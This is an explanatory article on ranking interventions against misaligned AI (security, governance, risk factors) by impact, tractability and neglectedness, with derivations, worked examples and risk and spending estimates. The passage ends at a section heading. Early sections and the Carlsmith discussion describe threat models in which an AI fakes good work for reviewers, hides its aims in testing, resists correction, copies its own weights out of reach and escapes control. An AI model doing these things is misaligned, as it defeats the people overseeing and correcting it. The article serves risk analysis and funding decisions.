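# Prioritising interventions against misaligned advanced AI by impact, tractability and neglectedness

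## What is being compared, and how the three criteria combine

Misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers, companies and governments think that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause a catastrophe. People who want to make that less likely can pay engineers to secure the computers that run AI, campaign for a law, or support diplomats who try to keep two nuclear powers at peace. Comparing such different options requires a common scale. The usual one in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, combines three criteria. Impact (also called importance or scale) is how much better the world would be if somebody solved the whole problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness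 is the percentage by which one extra dollar or worker would increase those resources. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of the good done per dollar.

### Misaligned AI and what people can do about it

Developers train an AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, the model weights, until the outputs score well on the training tasks. Systems with different underlying aims can score equally well. A system trained on human reviewers' approval may end up doing good work or doing work that looks good to reviewers, and nobody can tell which in cases the reviewers cannot check.

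The difference hardly matters in a chatbot that answers cooking questions, but it matters a great deal in a system that can plan over weeks, write and run its own software and reach the internet, because computing power, money and freedom from interference help with almost any aim. Such a system would have reason to hide its aims during testing and to resist correction afterwards. Researchers worry about a catastrophe in which many copies escape their developer's control, gain a hold on infrastructure or weapons, and kill humanity or leave it permanently unable to regain control.

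Information security aims to stop a model's weights from escaping its developer's control. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a thief may run a dangerous system without the developer's precautions. A system that sends its own weights elsewhere can also run where nobody can switch it off. For example, developers can require two employees to approve any access to the weights, and cap the rate at which data can leave the servers that hold them.

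Governance changes what developers must or may do. It mainly targets frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For example, a legislature might require them to let independent auditors test each new model for dangerous behaviour.

A third group of interventions targets risk factors instead of AI systems. A risk factor is a condition, such as war, that raises the probability of a catastrophe without being one itself. A government that is at war, or fears one, has strong reasons to deploy AI before anyone knows how to control it. Funding unofficial talks between Chinese and American security experts could therefore lower AI risk even if the experts never discussed AI.

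Nobody can know beforehand whether a given project will prevent a catastrophe, so the comparison has to use expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. It also has to use marginal value, the good done by the next dollar or worker, which can differ greatly from the average so far. For example, a fiftieth guard on a building adds very little safety, though the average over all fifty may still be fairly high because the first guard added a lot.

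### From informal criteria to an equation

Holden Karnofsky developed the criteria around 2013 as part of GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *ITN framework* (importance, tractability and neglectedness). His thinking developed gradually in blog posts and an interview between May 2013 and May 2014. He called neglectedness "uncrowdedness", and he applied the criteria to causes, meaning broad areas in which a donor might work. This informal version described what a donor should look for but had no rule for trading one criterion against another.

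The rule came from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a formula for the expected benefit of a dollar spent on research, and the formula turned out to resemble the informal criteria. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, then published a quantitative version with the names scale, solvability and neglectedness, and with problems instead of causes as the thing under assessment. EA Forum gives its definitions as three fractions:

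- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) later set out an alternative that replaces neglectedness with leverage, which compares the next dollar with the average dollar over the whole course of solving the problem. They made this change because of how progress responds to spending, which the derivation shows.

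### The derivation

Let I be the value of solving the whole problem, r the resources that people have put into it, and g(r) the fraction of the problem that those resources solve. The value achieved so far is I × g(r), and one more dollar adds the slope of that curve:

marginal value = I × g′(r)

This is the quantity a funder cares about, and neither tractability nor neglectedness appears in it. Both come in with one step of calculus. When r changes by a small amount, its natural logarithm, ln r, changes by that amount divided by r. So the slope per dollar equals the slope per unit of ln r, divided by r:

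I × g′(r) = I × (dg / d ln r) × (1/r)

On the right, I is impact, the middle factor is tractability, and 1/r is neglectedness. A tractability of 0.1 means that 1% more money solves another 0.1% of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase for a problem with $100 million in funding and a 0.1% increase for a problem with $1 billion.

Good per share of the problem, times share of the problem per percentage increase in resources, times percentage increase in resources per dollar, equals good per dollar. The units cancel meaningfully only if all three factors describe the same problem. An analyst who takes I from the whole danger of misaligned AI, but r from spending on audits alone, gets an impressive but wrong figure. Also, r is everything invested so far, which can be many times a single year's budget.

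Returns are logarithmic when g(r) = a × ln r + c, with a and c constant. The middle factor, dg / d ln r, then equals a at every level of spending, so each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem, a × ln 2, or about 0.69a. This is the case in which the split into three factors is useful, because tractability is a fixed property of the problem and 1/r captures all the effect of crowding.

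Separating tractability from neglectedness is awkward when returns are linear, as MacAskill and colleagues point out. If every dollar solves the same amount of the problem, so that g(r) = b × r, then tractability equals b × r and rises with spending. Neglectedness falls in the same proportion, so their product stays constant and a funder has no reason to prefer the problem with less funding.

### One example, two routes

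To apply this to AI risk, a funder needs a fixed sum and a few quantities. The standard increment here is an extra $10 million over two years. The reduction in risk it buys is measured in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| R | Probability of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI | 5% |
| f (pathway share) | Fraction of R that runs through the pathway an intervention acts on | 20% |
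| s (effect size) | Fraction of the pathway's risk that would go if the intended change happened | 50% |
| p (added probability) | How much likelier the standard increment makes the intended change, compared with not spending it | 2% |

All four values are illustrative, and published estimates of R in particular vary widely. Pathway shares need not add up to 100%, because a single catastrophe might require both a theft of model weights and a war, so that preventing either would stop it.

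Under the three criteria, the pathway's impact is R × f = 5% × 20% = 1 percentage point of risk, or 100 basis points. Suppose, again for illustration, that people have already spent $100 million addressing the pathway and that tractability is 0.1. The standard increment then raises resources by 10% and removes 0.1 × 10% = 1% of the pathway's risk, which is 1 basis point.

The direct route is to estimate how much a particular change, such as a new security practice or a new law, would reduce the risk, and how much the money would raise the probability of that change. This estimate doesn't take into account what others have spent. If the change would halve the pathway's risk, and $10 million raises the probability of the change from 10% to 12%, the expected reduction in risk is R × f × s × p = 5% × 20% × 50% × 2%, which is also 1 basis point.

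The two answers match because of the illustrative inputs. With real inputs they usually will not, so calculating twice can reveal inconsistent estimates. If an experienced lobbyist puts p at 10%, the increment removes 5% of the pathway's risk. Tractability must then be 0.5, which means that doubling all spending to date would remove about 35% of the risk. If the lobbyist finds that absurd, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

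Multiplying tractability by the percentage increase in spending assumes linear returns, but returns diminish as spending grows, so the estimate is accurate only for small increases. For the 10% increase here, an exactly logarithmic curve gives 0.95 basis points, so the error is trivial. If people had spent only $5 million before, the same $10 million would be a 200% increase, and the linear estimate would be a reduction of 20% of the pathway's risk, compared with 11% on the logarithmic curve.

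Averages can cause larger errors than tangents. MacAskill and colleagues remark, about their own three-factor product, that the expectation of a product does not usually equal the product of the expectations. The same is true of s × p. Suppose a legislature is equally likely to consider only a weak law or only a strong one. The weak law would remove 10% of the risk, and $10 million would raise its chance of passing by 4 percentage points. The strong law would remove 90%, but campaigning at this scale would not change its chances. The average p is 2% and the average s is 50%, as in the table, but the true expected effect is 0.2% of the pathway's risk, not 1%. Because the money helps only the weak law, an analyst who averages each input separately will overstate the effect fivefold.

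### How far to trust logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt (2015) made the best-developed case for the logarithmic curve in *The law of logarithmic returns*. He proposed that returns in a field of many disparate problems tend to vary with the logarithm of the resources invested. He called this a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a decent first approximation.

Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns assumes that the problems in a field differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, spread fairly evenly, and that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. People solve the easy ones first. There are about as many problems that cost around $1 million as problems that cost around $10 million, so solving the second group costs ten times as much and yields about the same benefit. Total benefit therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources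 spent. He found roughly similar curves whether people always pick the best remaining problem or know nothing about the problems and work on all of them in parallel. In one spreadsheet model of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, marginal returns should halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units of investment if the logarithmic law holds. Under the know-nothing strategy they fell by a factor of only 1.4, but with 200 problems the factor rose to 1.9.

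The evidence for logarithmic returns is suggestive. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending on finding them grew exponentially, which fits a logarithmic curve. Cotton-Barratt concedes that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation. He also cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who in 1978 inferred the same law from the pace of first-rate scientific discoveries. These cases come from science and industry, but several of the options against misaligned AI are lobbying. Cotton-Barratt mentions that the law might also hold for lobbying for a range of related policy changes, but he offers no data on this.

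The approximation is weakest early in a field's life, when returns may be higher than the curve implies, and late, when they may be lower. Cotton-Barratt reports a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors, and found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields and square-root behaviour in young ones. If work on misaligned AI, a young field, follows a square root, extra money still does less as the field grows, but its effect declines much more slowly than under a logarithm.

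Economists describe the whole family with one number, η, where marginal value is proportional to r to the power −η. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's returns in 2021 with an η of 0.375, and that Open Philanthropy tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default.

| Returns | η | Value of the next dollar after a tenfold rise in spending |
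|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | Unchanged |
| Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell | 0.375 | 42% of what it was |
| Square root | 0.5 | 32% |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 10% |

The choice of curve therefore determines how much neglectedness counts. If two problems differ only in that one has ten times the other's funding, an extra dollar achieves ten times as much on the less funded problem under a logarithmic curve, and about three times as much under a square-root curve.

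Where the logarithmic curve holds, it also limits how much tractability can vary, as Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. A problem with a tenth of the usual tractability needs ten doublings of resources, a thousandfold increase, to make the progress that one doubling makes on an ordinary problem. A problem with a hundredth of the usual tractability needs a hundred doublings, which would take more money than the world contains, so any problem that people could solve in practice must be more tractable than that. Impact and neglectedness can differ by far larger factors, so they will often settle a comparison between whole problems. The argument sets no such minimum for a single project, whose added probability may be zero.

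### Thresholds and increasing returns

Some efforts produce no benefit until they are nearly complete. A treaty that binds only after the last major power ratifies it reduces no risk at the halfway point. Here returns increase up to the threshold and stop afterwards, so 1/r ranks such efforts wrongly, because the neglected treaty is the one furthest from taking effect.

Cotton-Barratt argues that even when success is all or nothing, the expected benefits of working on a single problem of unknown difficulty should often scale with the logarithm of resources. If success is certain to come at some total cost between A and B, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain that cost, then the probability of success by the time spending reaches r is ln(r/A) / ln(B/A), and tractability is 1 / ln(B/A). If $100 million has already been spent without success, the illustrative tractability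 of 0.1 corresponds to a total cost somewhere between $100 million and about $2.2 trillion. A funder who was sure that a total of $10 billion would be enough would put tractability at about 0.22.

The smoothing disappears once people know where the threshold is. A treaty campaign that needs 67 votes in the United States Senate and can count on 50 has to win 17 more. Whether $10 million is enough to do that depends on who the undecided senators are. Unlike a smooth curve, a direct estimate of p can take this into account.

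Leverage is meant for cases where returns do not diminish logarithmically. MacAskill and colleagues split progress per dollar into the average progress per dollar over the whole problem and leverage, the ratio of current progress per dollar to that average. Suppose that removing a pathway's risk entirely would take $10 billion. Each $10 million then removes 0.1% of the risk on average. If the next $10 million would remove 1%, as in the worked example, leverage is 10. With linear returns, leverage is always 1 regardless of past spending, which fits the intuition that crowding is then irrelevant. With increasing returns, it starts below 1 and rises as spending grows. This method also requires estimating the total cost of a complete solution, which is harder to guess than tractability for most possible work on misaligned AI.

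### Objections to neglectedness

The forum writer Arepo would drop the neglectedness criterion altogether. *Against neglectedness* (Arepo, 2017) finds three faults in 80,000 Hours' definitions and calls each of them fatal. First, a problem that nobody has worked on has r = 0, so any spending is an infinite percentage increase and tractability is undefined. Second, the middle terms cancel, so one could just as well multiply and divide by any other quantity. Third, the percentage increase depends on what others gave earlier. For example, adding $100 to $100,000 is a 0.1% increase, while adding $200 to $1 million is a 0.02% increase, though the second donor gave twice as much.

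The formula does divide by zero when a problem has no resources, but this rarely matters. One commenter replied that the formula works when the added resources are small relative to those already there, and that an analyst can switch to absolute amounts for an untouched problem. The direct route never divides by r. The same commenter answered the point about dragons by saying that people split the fraction because the pieces are easier to estimate and compare than the whole. That is a fair defence of impact and of r, which somebody can at least try to count. It is a weaker defence of tractability, because an analyst can start with a hunch about good per dollar and pick the tractability that yields it, in which case the multiplication adds no information.

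The complaint about the two donors depends on whether returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic, the $200 does achieve less than the $100, because a million dollars has already paid for the easy work, but if returns do not diminish, the percentages are misleading. Arepo argues that diminishing returns are an empirical claim that should not be built into a definition, and lists ways in which they can fail. Early work may be needed to discover what the easy wins are. A small organisation has to avoid risks until it has proved itself. Donors and charities also often do not pick the best work first. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, Arepo counted four that appeared to focus on factory farming. In a field like that, a newcomer can find excellent opportunities however much money the field already has.

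One commenter replied that even if people chose at random, the best opportunities would gradually be taken. A follow-up comment added that this matters only to a newcomer who can choose better than the crowd. Arepo at first accepted that neglectedness roughly tracks the value of entering a field, other things being equal, and objected mainly to giving it the same weight as the other criteria. For instance, 80,000 Hours had listed the roughly $8 billion a year that the US government spent on climate change among the arguments against working on it. On reflection, Arepo doubted even the rough tracking. If people are sensible enough to pick the best work within a field, they should be sensible enough to pick the best field, so crowding would suggest that a field is worth entering. The reply was that people think much less carefully about which field to enter than about what to do within it.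 This seems right for AI risk, where profession and nationality steer many people into their field before they compare problems.

Another commenter on the same post found a numerical error that is easy to repeat. Villagers gain a total of 5 units of well-being if each receives $1,000, 9 if each receives $2,000, 12 for $3,000, 14 for $4,000 and 15 for $5,000. Each has received $2,000 so far, so another $1,000 would add 3 units. An analyst who measures tractability per doubling sees that another $2,000 would add 5 units, halves that for $1,000, and gets 2.5. This is too low because the first half of a doubling adds more well-being than the second. In the worked example, the same shortcut would put the effect of $10 million at 0.69 basis points, about a quarter below the exact logarithmic figure. Analysts can avoid the error by estimating tractability for the size of increase they are considering.

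Counting neglectedness twice does far more damage, and the informal criteria make it easy to do. Suppose problem A has received $100 million and problem B $1 billion, and they are otherwise alike, with logarithmic returns. A dollar does ten times as much for A. An expert asked "how easy is it to make progress?" may well think of progress per dollar, notice the untouched opportunities in A, and rate it ten times as tractable. The analyst then multiplies by A's tenfold neglectedness and reports a hundredfold advantage. The error comes from using the everyday meaning of tractability in a formula that needs the technical one. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025), an unpolished draft, argues that a large share of the published criticisms apply to the informal version but not the formal one. That is true of double counting, but thresholds are a problem for the formal version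 too.

### Whole problems and single projects

Dickens (2016) argues in *Evaluation Frameworks* that donors almost always choose between interventions, which are proposed solutions, rather than between problems. Importance, tractability and neglectedness describe the problem that an intervention addresses, so a high score shows that an area is likely to contain good projects, but not whether a particular project is one of them. A crowded area can also contain an excellent project that everybody has overlooked.

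Dickens argues that marginal impact is what ultimately matters and that the three criteria are a proxy for it. He accepts the proxy for a first look at an area, when nobody yet knows what there is to fund. But he thinks a donor who knows enough to estimate an intervention's marginal impact should do so and set the criteria aside. To make that estimate, he starts with what the intervention has achieved, looks for reasons why extra money might achieve more or less in future, and adjusts the answer for the strength of the evidence. He had used a looser form of this method to decide on a donation to Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group whose past results he could examine.

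A reply in the comments, from 80,000 Hours, accepted much of this. It recommended directly estimating benefits per unit of cost for established interventions with a track record, but put more weight on the problem and the quality of the team for new areas and young organisations. It also suggested that donors ultimately fund organisations rather than interventions. Organisations revise or replace their plans or move into neighbouring work, and those in a promising area have better places to move to. The reply added that funders who stay within an area build up knowledge that improves their later grants, unlike those who scatter money over unrelated projects.

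Projects against misaligned AI fall between the two cases. There is no record of AI catastrophes averted, so Dickens's starting point, historical impact, is missing for the outcome that matters most. But there are records for the intermediate steps. Legislatures have passed or rejected safety laws in other industries, companies have adopted or refused security standards, and governments have signed or abandoned arms agreements. These records help estimate p, and sometimes s. An estimate of R × f × s × p can use them directly, whereas there is no comparable record for the tractability of "AI governance" as a whole. The direct estimate is therefore the better main estimate for a particular $10 million project. The three criteria are still a useful check on it, especially when the project's backers supplied p.

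## How much harm is at stake and how much is already spent

Every case depends on R, the probability of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and on the resources already committed to preventing one. Nobody knows either to within a factor of ten. Estimates of R describe different events over different periods, and the total for resources depends heavily on what people count.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

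The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Of these, 1,321 answered a question about how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). That study put the same question to 241 language models, but the models learned from human writing on the subject, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

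Expected value is proportional to R, so an analyst who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which is about three times the median. The median is less affected by people who write down 90% without much thought. The illustrations use 5%, which matches the median but is low compared with the mean.

The survey question set no date and did not mention misalignment, so the answers also cover deliberate misuse. Wording can greatly affect the answers to such surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date moved by more than 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labour instead of machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. Answers also depend on who is surveyed. The audience at a public event at Harvard University, asked nearly the same question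 as the researchers, gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more recent and specifies the date and the event. It reports forecasts that a standing panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median forecast for such a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Weighting the slow scenario at 5/8 and the rapid one at 3/8 gives 5%. This is only a rough check, because medians do not strictly combine this way and progress could fall between the two scenarios. The event also differs from the one R describes, because it includes misuse and excludes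 a takeover that kills few people.

Prominent individuals often give higher numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time horizon in the cited statement. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Journalists tend to quote people because their numbers are striking, so these figures are weak evidence of what a typical researcher thinks.

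### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, in which participants answer questions, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The study ran in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries and covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts judged severity only for risks they said they knew about, and 125 said they knew about AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones.

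For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new measures specific to AI ("business as usual"), and once assuming that they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks ("pragmatic mitigations"). For misalignment, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was 9% with the mitigations. This was 8 points lower than under business as usual, so the business-as-usual probability must have been about 17%.

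The study's threshold for a catastrophe is much lower than the one behind the undated 5% estimate, so these figures are less alarming than they look beside it. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a bad enough computer worm could cause without threatening humanity's future. The answer format may also have raised the numbers, because people who have to spread points over five levels may well leave a few on the worst one. Even with mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content. Saeri and colleagues warn that risk specialists may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters, and that worried experts may be more likely to volunteer.

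| Estimate | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | The same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 1% / 5% / 10% |
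| Saeri and colleagues, business as usual | Misaligned AI causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | Mean about 17% |
| Saeri and colleagues, pragmatic mitigations | The same | 2030 | Mean 9% |

The fall from 17% to 9% is not a measure of tractability, which the study did not assess. The mitigation scenario had no budget or list of policies, so each expert may have imagined a different package. Without a cost, nobody can convert the 8-point fall into a share of the problem solved per increase in resources. Analysts also cannot add the probabilities of different risks together, because the categories overlap. For example, "Dangerous capabilities", at 21.5% under business as usual, also includes harm from misaligned systems.

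### Building R from conditional steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the question into parts in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened:

1. Building AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks becomes possible and affordable: 65%.
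2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that are still attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control: 40%.
6. That loss of control is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

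Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to make the final estimate too low, because people are reluctant to write 97% even when a step is nearly certain. Six steps at 90% multiply to 53%. People also find it hard to condition each step on the earlier ones. The fifth probability should be estimated on the assumption that powerful, badly designed systems have already done enormous damage, and someone who forgets this may write 40% where 60% would be right. This change alone would raise Carlsmith's product to nearly 8%. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares argued in 2022 that there are many routes to disaster, so a list of things that must all go wrong is the wrong starting point.

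A single guess at R may instead be too high, because psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. Estimating each step separately at least lets a critic say which number is wrong. But Carlsmith's six steps cover only one route to catastrophe by one date, and leaving out other routes can only make the total too low. His 5% is therefore low, by his own reasoning, as an estimate of all the risk from misaligned AI.

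The steps also help estimate an intervention's effect. If better emergency planning cut the fifth step from 40% to 30%, the product of all six would fall by a quarter, whatever the values of the other five.

### The case for a very small risk

Many thoughtful people put R far below 5%. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, specialists gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Extinction is a narrower event than R, but the two groups still differ when they consider the same event.

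One reason for low estimates is that killing or subduing everyone is very hard, and people would react long before it happened. Some experts on the institute's 2026 panel argued along these lines, expecting smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. That may be right, but it partly assumes that the work a funder is considering will succeed. If the rules would come anyway, R is low and extra money adds little. But if they would come only because somebody had drafted them and built support beforehand, the low estimate is no reason to stop funding that work.

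An AI system that was trained to win reviewers' approval, and deceives them to get it, is misaligned whether or not we call approval its own goal. This weakens the objection of some Delphi panellists, who doubted that AI systems have goals of their own and thought that any harm would come from human values built into them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI is a "normal technology". In their view, institutions adopt powerful tools slowly, which leaves decades to adapt and keep control. They also argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is neither a record of similar past events nor a tested theory to base them on. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that evidence on AI risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, but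 adds that waiting for conclusive data could leave society exposed. A funder has to act on some value of R, because even spending nothing implies one.

With R at 0.38% instead of 5%, the worked example's $10 million would buy 0.08 basis points instead of 1. The effect of every other intervention against misaligned AI would shrink by the same factor, so their ranking would not change. A low R matters when comparing these interventions with alternatives such as malaria nets, or when an intervention has other benefits. Preventing a great-power war saves lives even if AI turns out to be harmless, so it looks relatively better when R is smaller. The ranking can also change if R and the effect sizes depend on each other. For example, if R is high because misalignment is extremely hard to prevent, audits may find the problem without anybody knowing how to fix it.

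### How much would be worth spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what a society should pay to lower the risk even if it cared only about people alive today. He starts from the value of about $10 million that United States agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. He notes that Americans gave up around 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

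His model weighs spending now against the chance of losing all later consumption. If s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, the best s satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so s is also about 1.8% of income.

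In the full model, the effectiveness of spending changes with the amount spent. The baseline assumes a 1% risk ten years away. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending one year's entire GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best share to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, in which the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. He told Gilson (2026) that the best level of spending was at least 1% of American GDP, which is over $310 billion a year.

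This result depends heavily on how effective the spending is, and Jones has no data on that. The simulations draw the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from a range of 0% to 99%. Jones reports that if spending is five times less effective than in the baseline, the best amount to spend is zero. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, whose title claims a shortfall of over a thousandfold, asked what risk reduction per dollar Jones had assumed, and observed that many people in the field accuse one another of making the risk worse.

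The arithmetic also seems wrong. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 a person. Even the first dollars, which do the most good in this model, return about 40 cents each, so the best amount to spend should be zero. The discrepancy appears to come from the units of time in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income, but the equation compares only one year's sacrifice with the value of the rest of a life. If so, the shares above are too high. Spending would be easier to justify if the risk were larger. At 5%, the same year's GDP would remove 1.25 percentage points, worth $125,000 a person.

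A funder could learn little about the next $10 million from an optimum for a whole economy, even a correct one. In Jones's baseline, $10 million removes about a hundred-thousandth of a basis point of risk, because he spreads the effect over trillions of dollars. The worked example gave 1 basis point, about 90,000 times as much, because it assumed that the first money spent goes to much easier work. Whether the next $10 million would also go to easier work depends on how much has already been spent.

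### Counting the people and the money

The number of people working on AI safety is easier to estimate than the money spent on it. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and other work. 80,000 Hours estimated about 400 people in 2022. The two estimates used different methods, but together they suggest growth of around 40% a year.

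Published sums of money cover only parts of the field:

- **Philanthropy.** Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in one call for proposals in early 2025.
- **Government institutes.** The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The United States Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American counterpart in 2024.
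- **Developers.** OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported the next year, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received it.

Budgets like these are hard to add up. A government institute may spend much of its money on dangers other than misalignment, such as criminals who use AI. An analyst who counts both a university grant and the salary it pays counts the same money twice. Developers' spending is the hardest to classify, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

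A workable rule is to count existing spending to the extent that it uses up opportunities new money would otherwise fund. If a developer has already paid for a method of detecting deception and published it, a donor can no longer fund that advance, whatever the developer's motive was. Work that the developer keeps secret counts for much less, because outsiders may have to pay for it again. Volunteer work also counts, valued at what it would cost to replace the volunteers.

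Assuming an illustrative cost of $250,000 per person a year, including overheads, the field's 1,100 people imply spending of roughly $275 million in 2025. At 40% annual growth, total spending through 2025 is about 3.5 times that, or just under $1 billion. The last two rows below add illustrative sums for work the headcount misses and for money still to come.

| What the total includes | Total | Increase from an extra $10 million |
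|---|---|---|
| Specialists' work in 2025 | $275 million | 3.6% |
| All specialists' work to the end of 2025 | $1 billion | 1% |
| The same, plus $2 billion of overlapping work by developers and governments | $3 billion | 0.33% |
| The same, plus $10 billion that others will spend in time to matter | $13 billion | 0.08% |

The field looks almost fifty times as neglected in the first row as in the last. But tractability has to describe the same body of work as the total. Multiplying the first row's 3.6% by a tractability estimated for the last row would exaggerate the value of the money almost fiftyfold.

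### Why later money counts

Suppose the dangerous period begins in 2035, people have spent $1 billion so far, and other funders will spend $9 billion more before then. If a donor pays for an easy piece of research today, the funder who would have paid for it later moves on to the next-easiest project, and later funders shift in the same way. By 2035, the donor has therefore added one more project, the easiest one that the $10 billion would not have covered. If returns are logarithmic, the donor's money is worth a tenth of what it would be worth if spending stopped now.

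OpenAI's foundation said in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to health research and to making society resilient to AI. If even a tenth of that funded work against misaligned AI, it would exceed the total in the headcount estimate.

Nobody knows how much money will eventually be spent on the problem, and putting the average forecast into the formula understates the proportional increase from a donation. If the eventual total is equally likely to be $2 billion or $10 billion, an extra $10 million is an increase of either 0.5% or 0.1%, which averages 0.3%. Dividing by the average total of $6 billion gives only 0.17%. The possibility that funding stays scarce deserves extra weight because a donation would do the most good in that case.

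Later money should count only if it could do the same job in time. A billion dollars in 2032 cannot influence a law passed in 2027 or quickly produce researchers with five years' experience. If the danger comes sooner than expected, most of the later money will arrive too late, and $10 million spent now will be worth much more than the last row of the table indicates.

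## What experts say when asked to score interventions

Even a funder who knows R and how much has already been spent must guess what the next $10 million could achieve. Several groups have asked experts that question or a similar one, and two of them turned the answers into rankings, using criteria close to impact, tractability and neglectedness. Both panels thought that securing AI systems is important but slow and expensive. That finding is useful, but the scores are much too coarse to show how much risk a dollar removes, and one person changing their mind can move a project far up or down the list.

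### A survey of technical research

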